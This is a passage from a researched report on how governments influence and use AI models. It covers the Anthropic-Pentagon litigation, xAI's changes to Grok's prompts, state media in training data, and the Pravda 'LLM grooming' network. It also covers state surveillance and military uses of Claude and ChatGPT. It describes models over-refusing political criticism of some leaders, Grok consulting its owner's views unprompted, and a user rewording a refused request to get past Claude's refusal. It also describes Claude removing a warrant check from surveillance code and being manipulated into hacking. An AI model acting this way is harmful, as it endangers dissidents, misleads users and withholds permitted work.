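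The lawsuit undermined parts of this case. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not contradict this. The government's lawyers instead argued that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". The questioning of an operation turned out to be a remark by one unnamed executive to another vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

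Michael had better grounds for another complaint. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably think that having to call a software company gave it a veto. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, developed this point after the August ruling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

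Justice Department lawyers also argued at a hearing on 30 July that AI models pose a special problem because they are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to WNYC. Nobody can fully inspect a model's weights for hidden behaviour, but the argument applies equally to the OpenAI, Google and xAI models that the government continued to buy.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin heard the San Francisco case and blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Her final ruling on 27 August barred them permanently, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

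Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand, in violation of the Fifth. She also found that the Pentagon had broken the supply chain law, which required it to consider milder measures first, because nothing in the record showed that it had done so. In her view, Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from unrelated dealings with the company.

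Lin's finding about motive rests largely on what officials did. Michael's memo came after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile party, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model skilled at finding software flaws, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Lin considered none of this consistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models, so the only remaining difference was "trust", and the government distrusted Anthropic because of what the company had said.

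The ruling did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor and that her order did not stop the government from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. The Pentagon could presumably keep requiring "any lawful use" from other vendors. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

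### The separate case in Washington

Anthropic's other case, which concerns a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, the court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI in wartime.

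At the hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI is. "This is a fundamental black box," Neomi Rao said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, Rao and Gregory Katsas, both Trump appointees, upheld the designation. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarises the majority's reasons. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic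 refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also said that the president and the secretary should weigh the risks.

The majority's point about refusals has some basis, since Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. It is also hard to describe a model that openly declines a task as an example of sabotage. Henderson made a similar argument in dissent, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

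The two courts applied different laws, so their decisions can both stand, but their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin read the posts of 27 February as evidence that officials wanted to punish a critic, while the majority in Washington saw a dispute over contract terms. Both descriptions fit part of the record. The Pentagon had demanded the clause for months before the quarrel became public, but that does not explain why the arts endowment had to give up Claude.

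For now, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of work done by the military and its contractors. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, and ABC News reported that the ruling was still in effect on the day of the Washington decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

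### Grok and its owner

The clearest changes to an American model's political answers came from the company that developed it. Four episodes in 2025 show how quickly staff at xAI, which Elon Musk controls, could change what Grok said, sometimes without intending the result.

In February users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had added the line without asking, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The company then began publishing its prompts.

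In July, days after Musk announced that Grok had improved, its published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok soon praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed instructions that were active for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist users. The next version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before it answered questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. According to xAI, nobody had told it to. The model had identified who made it and searched for its maker's opinion, and the company changed the prompt to stop this.

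Most of these changes would probably have happened even if the government had no power to reward or hurt xAI. Musk had made the same claims about white South Africans himself and had complained in public that Grok was too left-wing, so his views are enough to explain the changes, whether he gave an instruction or an employee guessed what he wanted. The February episode is harder to classify. Musk was then working for Trump in the White House, so a prompt that protected them served both the company's owner and the head of government. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that an official asked for it.

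The government remained an xAI customer. The Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, the same month that Grok praised Hitler. Anthropic won an agreement of the same size that month but lost its standing with the Pentagon seven months later over two restrictions on how its models could be used. This contrast is weak evidence that the administration wants models to share its politics, because xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic had not.

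### The legal position compared with China's

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the political rules | Those that federal agencies buy | Any that a company offers to the mainland public |
| Required content | Truthful and nonpartisan answers, with any deliberate slant disclosed | Nothing that threatens the socialist system, national unity or the country's image |
| Approval before a public launch | The order requires none | Security assessment and filing with the regulator |
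| Penalty | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model | Suspension of the service and possible prosecution |
| Challenge in court | Anthropic won one case and lost another, which it is contesting | Possible against some official decisions, but courts answer to the Communist Party |

A Chinese company that refuses to censor can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the public, whereas Anthropic refused the Pentagon, kept its limits and went on selling Claude to nearly everyone else. Americans who dislike the administration's idea of neutrality can also choose a model whose developer ignores it, because the order doesn't bind companies that don't sell to the government.

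Unlike China's Interim Measures, which don't exempt true statements, the American order requires accuracy, at least on paper. An official could still abuse the word "neutral", and the order's attack on DEI suggests how. But a vendor could cite the order in its own defence, or ignore the official if it was willing to lose the contract.

Refusal can still be expensive. Lin cited unrebutted evidence that the full set of measures would cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. Anthropic could afford to sue and obtained a first order within three weeks. A smaller company might have given in quietly, leaving no court record. The known disputes may therefore understate the government's influence.

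If Lin is right, officials used the power of the whole federal government to make an example of a critic. That resembles what Glasius calls an authoritarian practice, but the definition requires an organised pattern, which China's censorship of models plainly has and this single dispute lacks. A judge stopped most of the punishment, and the company kept criticising the government.

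## Can a government influence models built in another country?

China never licensed ChatGPT and the US government has no contract with DeepSeek, so neither government can apply pressure by withdrawing one. A government can still affect a foreign model through the text that the model learns from or looks up, or by threatening the developer's local business. The evidence is strongest for training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six studies which together suggest that state control of the media already shifts the answers of American models. Five of the six concern China, where the researchers could link newspaper articles to government scripts.

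### State-scripted text in the training data

Waight and colleagues looked for wording from state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models that includes about 189 million documents in Chinese. They took the wording from 530,694 newspaper articles, published between 2012 and 2022, that appear to follow a script from the central government, and from 198,872 articles on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

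Two documents counted as a match if the overlap between their five-word sequences scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold is low because web pages carry adverts and other material around an article. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either one document from the other or both from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did. Most matches share passages rather than whole articles.

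By this test, 1.64% of the Chinese documents, or about 3.1 million, overlapped with state-coordinated text. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. For documents about football and the weather, it was close to the average.

The state-coordinated matches outnumber the documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, of which there are about 76,000, by 41 to one. That ratio compares copied passages with pages from a single website. When Waight and colleagues searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to one. Only 12% of the state matches came from a known government or news site. The other 2.7 million or so were elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked every official site would still collect them.

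OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words of each and asked for the rest. Three GPT models and two Claude models reproduced the ending exactly or nearly for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. Their rates for common phrases from the general Chinese web were no higher. The models had therefore very probably been trained on state-coordinated text, though perhaps as quoted by other outlets. The test can't measure how much of it was in their training data.

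### What the text does to a model

Ideally, researchers would train the same commercial model with and without the scripted news, but that would cost too much. For the third study, the team instead used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They further pretrained copies of it, each on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted articles, unscripted articles from the state-controlled press on similar topics and dates, or general Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English.

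For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with that of a copy that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. A result of 50% would mean no change. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from training on any Chinese text, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect.

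One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered in Chinese that it is, and so did the copy trained on general web pages. The copy trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

The effect also appeared in other languages. It was largest in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones.

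This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text themselves, so it is the best evidence of causation. It probably overstates the effect, because the last text a model is trained on tends to influence it most, and Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles after nearly everything else. In a commercial model's training data, such articles would normally be scattered among billions of other pages, and the developer would do far more post-training afterwards.

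### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in both languages. Waight and colleagues translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favorable to its subject, without knowing which was originally in Chinese. On questions about China, they chose the Chinese-language answer in 75.3% of pairs. On other subjects, they chose it in 52.8% of pairs, which is no different from guessing.

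The team then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The judges rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China in 72.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, so in both families the figure was higher for the more powerful model. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference on Britain or the United States. Counting refusals would miss this slant, since the American models in Pan and Xu's tests almost never refused in either language.

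Researchers' questions may differ from those people actually ask, so for the fifth study, the team took 822 questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a published collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. The gap between languages appeared again in every model. The WildChat questions are the better test, because people wrote the website questions for human readers.

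Half of the Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT in the team's WildChat sample were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a text for work, and 30% were for information or an opinion. Slanted answers may therefore spread in essays that users present as their own. China blocks ChatGPT, so many of the people affected are probably Chinese speakers abroad, whom the country's censors can't reach directly.

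### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. It covered 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Hungary and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language. In these countries, one government has an unusually large influence over what people write in the language. The 70% rule excludes languages spoken widely in many countries, such as Arabic and Spanish.

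Waight and colleagues asked each of four GPT and Claude models about 134 questions per country about the country's leaders, institutions and political system, once in English and once in the local language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in the local language favoured the government compared with those in English. Where the press was freest, the answers in both languages were similar or the local-language ones were slightly more critical.

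The pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which suggests that those languages are not simply more positive about everything. Comparing against Spanish or Chinese instead of English also made little difference in most cases. But countries with unfree media differ from Norway in other ways. Many have less text online, and developers probably do less post-training in their languages. Some of the favourable text may also come from citizens who are afraid to criticise, which would be an effect of state power but would not require state-written news.

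### How much the six studies prove together

Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive. The text in CulturaX may not resemble what OpenAI uses, a memorised phrase may have had no effect on a model's opinions, and Llama 2 is much smaller than a commercial model. The comparisons between languages cover the commercial models themselves but can't identify the cause of the gap. The researchers argue that state media control best explains all six results. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they add that they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models in the past.

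The main rival explanation is that people who write in Chinese are on average friendlier to China than people who write in English, even when they aren't following a state script. The Llama 2 experiment suggests this explains some of the gap, since general web text also made the model more favourable. The share of GPT-4o's 84% that comes from state scripts is unknown. English is not a neutral standard either. The gap between the two languages would look the same whether Chinese sources flattered Beijing or English-language ones were unfair to it, although the answer that called China a democracy almost certainly reflects flattery.

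Using models as judges adds some uncertainty. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models. A judge's preference for its own family's style would do little harm, because both answers in a pair came from the same model, but its political slant or a bad translation could matter more. The team had every pair judged in both languages. For the fourth study, it also corrected the results against the majority view of three research assistants, and the correction barely changed them. For the 37 countries, it tried other judges, but this would not catch an error that all of them share. A judge that only picks a winner also can't measure the size of a difference, so Claude Opus could reach 88% with just one warmer adjective per answer.

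On the same kind of question, judges rated DeepSeek's R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o for 99% of prompts, in both languages. Controlling a model's developer seems to give a government much more influence than controlling the text that foreign developers collect.

### The replication on newer models

Nature took almost a year and a half to review the paper, and by then its models were out of date. The team reran the studies and put the results on a companion website, *Model Audit*, which covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six models judged the answers, and the team excluded from each model's result any question it refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions, so its result covers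 only about three-quarters of the test.

A small gap between a model's Chinese and English answers doesn't prove that the model is neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap was fairly small, with the Chinese answer more favourable to China 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised China's "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, using a formula like the one behind the Arena's ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times those of the average model, so it would give the more favourable answer in roughly 98% of comparisons with an average model.

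Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers in the newer models, across the 37 countries and China. A value of −1 would mean that press freedom predicted the language gap perfectly. Averaging over many questions removes much of the random variation, so the relationship would be weaker for any single answer.

Messing also found that newer models complete state-media phrases far more often than the older ones, but some of that rise may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much, and a match anywhere in the answer counted. The finding that each model completes state-media phrases at least as often as ordinary web phrases is more reliable, because both kinds of phrase were tested in the same way.

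Taiwan is an obvious place to look for such effects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* describes a test of 17 American, French and Chinese models on ten questions about the island's sovereignty, asked in English and in the traditional characters used there. Only GPT-4o Mini had a perfect score in both languages; GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. Ten questions is a small sample, but the Llama 2 experiment had already shown that text from mainland China can affect answers in traditional characters.

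### When a chatbot searches the web

Text published by a state can also affect a chatbot's answers after training, if the chatbot finds it while looking something up. In July 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers to ordinary questions in Mandarin and 24% in English. When asked in Mandarin whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the French company Mistral's chatbot answered yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. When asked in English, it answered that there was no credible evidence of such a petition.

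Microsoft's Copilot repeated the same claim and cited AmigoNews, an English-language site that a French government agency has linked to Chinese state media employees. False claims about Taiwan succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 20% for those about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because few international outlets cover Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state media dominate the search results.

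The overall difference between languages is more reliable than the scores for each chatbot, which are based on only 20 answers per language. Meta AI's rate, for example, rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly worse in English. Lin and Blachez overstate the Nature result when they write that almost a quarter of the text about Chinese leaders and institutions overlapped with state media, because that figure was for the most affected keyword.

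### Russia's Pravda network

Russia's Pravda network seems to target chatbots more deliberately than Chinese officials, who may have written their scripts with only human readers in mind. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard describes the network as a Moscow-based operation that aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. BGNES's *Russian misinformation infects AI chatbots* reports that it started in April 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and had grown to cover 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites produce no original journalism and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in millions of articles. Meduza (2025) explains that this method is called "LLM grooming" and involves flooding the web with claims in the hope that models will learn them or chatbots will find them.

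NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. All ten did so at least once, and seven cited Pravda articles as sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the fact-checking notes that users add to posts on X. Models could pick up the network's claims through these more respectable sources.

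A month later, a second study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found a much lower figure. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, repeating each one four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support the claim. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

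The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, wrote some of them to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and counted some answers that mentioned a claim only to dispute it. In their own test, the chatbots linked to Pravda almost only when asked about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered, such as particular laboratories in Armenia. They call such subjects "data voids" and conclude that missing information is a bigger problem than Russian manipulation.

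The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. A network that publishes on subjects nobody else covers will be found for that reason, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that Pravda has changed what chatbots say about well-covered events. They are weaker evidence about obscure subjects or smaller languages, because the researchers asked every question in English on a single day. Most of the links also came from one product, Copilot, which suggests that its search engine was responsible. Neither team showed that Pravda's articles had changed a model's weights.

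At least one government has openly paid to try to influence models built in another country. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, an American firm run by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered in the United States as a foreign agent for Israel. Its $6 million contract included websites and other content meant to affect how GPT models frame their answers. The registration is good evidence of what Israel wanted to buy, but it would take before-and-after tests to find out whether any chatbot's answers changed.

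### India and Gemini

Governments can also threaten a foreign company directly. In February 2024 an Indian journalist asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Nover's *A warning from India* reports that it cited his party's Hindu nationalism, crackdown on dissent and use of violence against religious minorities. The journalist's screenshots showed that Gemini gave no such answer about Donald Trump or Volodymyr Zelensky.

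Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, responded on X that the answer directly violated India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal code (Deccan Herald, 2024). In March, a few weeks before a general election, the government issued an advisory on AI. Its demands included labels warning that a system may be wrong, pop-up notices for users and traceable metadata in AI-generated content (Internet Governance Project, 2024).

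Google told an Indian newspaper that it had "worked quickly to address this issue", the South China Morning Post reported. It did not say whether it had changed the model, its instructions or a filter, so the public record shows only that Google reported a fix after a minister's legal threat. Google also had another reason to hurry, as it was already under attack that week for Gemini's historical images. Screenshots are poor evidence of what changed. The technology policy expert Pranesh Prakash, quoted in Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply*, pointed out that a language model can give opposite answers to the same question at different times. To establish what Google changed, someone would have had to ask Gemini the question many times before and after the fix.

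The complaint about unequal treatment was reasonable. A chatbot that discusses whether Modi is a fascist but avoids the question for other leaders is inconsistent, whether or not the allegation is true. Google could have fixed this by answering all three questions properly, but a threat of prosecution gives a company more reason to answer none of them.

### Turkey and Grok

Turkey went further and used its courts. In July 2025, after an update that had reportedly loosened its filters, Grok replied to users on X with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the Prophet Muhammad, and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. On 9 July, a court in Ankara ordered a block. The Turkish news site Bianet first described a nationwide ban on the chatbot, but Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported a block on some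 of its content. Turkish Minute's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security* puts the number of blocked posts at 50.

In September a second order covered Grok's whole account on X, on grounds of national security and public order. *Türkiye blocks access to Grok’s X account over national security concerns*, from Hürriyet Daily News, reports that X had not enforced the order by 12 September. Bianet says the order did not affect the version of Grok built into X, so people in Turkey could have kept using it even if X had complied. The courts have not limited their orders to obscene insults. *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*, from Stockholm Center for Freedom, describes another order in a case involving allegations about stock-market dealings.

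These orders restricted posts Grok had already written and did not require xAI to alter the model. xAI did change Grok in July. It said it had "taken action to ban hate speech", according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), but this statement may have referred to Grok's praise of Hitler that month. The change probably also reduced Grok's insults to Erdoğan, but there is no good evidence that the Turkish court caused the change.

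### Foreign laws that nobody has to enforce

A model sometimes behaves as if its user were subject to another country's law. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers working from an address in Australia asked the models for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about places that restrict political speech, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about freer ones. These averages include results from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

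Some of the clearest cases, however, involved American models. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, but wrote every one about Donald Trump and King Charles. Each leader was tested only five times. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models cited a supposed general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised Trump without mentioning it.

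The Oversight Board could not determine the cause and warns that a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable. The models may have learned from their training text that such criticism is dangerous. Their developers may also have taught them to avoid helping anyone break local laws, since most of these companies tell their users to obey those laws. Concern for the user is a defensible reason to refuse when the user is in Bangkok and could go to prison for a flyer, though a warning would help that person more. It makes little sense when the user is in Australia. Developers do not have to build models this way, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

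## Which governments use the leading models for surveillance and war?

Some of the most detailed evidence of Chinese police using a large language model involves Claude, which is made by the American company Anthropic. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, Iranian security units used it to profile dissidents, and the US military reportedly used it to prepare strikes on Iran. Governments therefore often use models from developers based in other countries.

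The evidence varies in strength. US officials have admitted that AI helped them choose targets in Iran, but the evidence that Claude was involved comes mostly from press reports. Much of what outsiders know about how Chinese and Iranian agencies use AI comes from the American companies whose models those agencies used. The companies can examine what the users typed but publish only summaries.

### Police, courts and prisons in China

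*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the Chinese state uses AI on its own population throughout the criminal justice system, from police surveillance to prosecutors, courts and prisons. It was published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank founded by the Australian government. StratNews Global lists among its findings predictive policing, vast biometric networks, and systems that scan and delete online posts within seconds. The Human Rights Foundation highlights the finding that the Communist Party now uses large language models, alongside other kinds of AI, to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads.

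Much of this technology, such as camera networks that recognise faces, doesn't need a language model like Qwen or DeepSeek. ASPI's work is therefore better evidence that the Chinese state uses AI for repression than that it uses those two models. Their use would be hard to detect, because a police force can download the weights and run them on its own computers.

### Chinese accounts on ChatGPT

OpenAI has twice reported banning accounts that seemed to come from China and sought help with surveillance. In February 2025, it described a group of ChatGPT accounts that were active during mainland Chinese business hours (OpenAI, 2025). Their users used them to write sales pitches for social media monitoring tools and to debug the tools' code. The tools ran on other developers' models.

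The second report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), followed in October and concerned people "apparently linked" to Chinese government entities. One project was a "probe" for searching X, Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and other platforms for content that its operators considered extremist, or that concerned ethnicity, religion or politics. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* reports that the users allegedly worked for a government client and reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location. They asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material, but OpenAI said they had not used its models for the monitoring itself.

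In these cases, people used an American chatbot to plan and sell surveillance, but the cases don't show that any agency used the resulting tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people the company bans increasingly combine several models, so one surveillance project may depend on both American and Chinese developers.

### Security agencies that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes uses that go well beyond planning. It covers accounts that Anthropic banned between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists the main surveillance cases linked to governments.

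| User, as Anthropic identifies it | What the user did with Claude | Anthropic's confidence in the link |
|---|---|---|
| A city cyber police unit in China | Queried a government surveillance database and wrote daily reports on politically sensitive incidents | No level given |
| A local state security bureau in China | Wrote daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad | No level given |
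| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence operation | Compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong | No level given |
| Two units tied to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies | Built surveillance software and analysed opposition accounts | High |
| A consultant to Mali's state intelligence service | Designed a national phone surveillance platform | "Likely" |

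Some of the Chinese work could have led directly to people being punished. Someone at a police academy asked Claude for a report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning officials, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring their movements. The state security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote its staff a manual on using AI for this work, which suggests the practice had become routine.

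Claude also replaced staff in the religious affairs operation, which had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. The office used templates to collect each target's scandals and anything officials could use as leverage. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thinks AI has made state surveillance cheaper without much changing whom governments watch (Axios, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

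In Iran, one of the two units belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit built a browser extension that looked like a tool for finding prayer times but collected the identities of social media users. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but complied with many requests for surveillance software. Such requests are harder for a model to recognise as misuse because code that collects data from web pages looks much the same whether it is for a shop or a secret police force.

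### Mali's phone surveillance platform

According to Anthropic, a single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for Mali's surveillance system, Lakana 360. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, can identify a speaker who changes SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption.

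Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part of the system that writes an intelligence file on any phone number. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detain and abduct journalists and opposition figures, so the people in those files may be in danger.

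Claude wrote software for the platform but doesn't run inside it. The files come from a language model, which Anthropic doesn't name, on the agency's own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this didn't affect the platform, which was already in place. Klein told Axios that other users have moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards caused them too much trouble.

### Espionage and weapons

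State hackers have used Claude too. Fortune (2025) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world. In 2026 Anthropic described a Russian operation against Ukrainian and European governments and connected it to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group.

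A defence researcher in China with links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences and other institutions used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. An Iran-linked user used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces from public photographs, satellite imagery and ship transponder data. People on both sides of the US-Iran conflict have therefore used the same American model.

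All of these attributions come from Anthropic, which sold the service. It publishes technical indicators that other investigators can look for, but not the conversations that would let them check who the users were. Anthropic may have an interest in drawing attention to foreign adversaries, especially since the Pentagon has called it a security risk. But it also admits in the report that Claude sometimes complied across many sessions before anyone stepped in, which is embarrassing for the company.

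The cases can't show that Chinese police prefer American models, because Anthropic and OpenAI can see only their own users. An officer who ran Qwen on a police server would never appear in their reports.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program and lets officers plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets and help rank them. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

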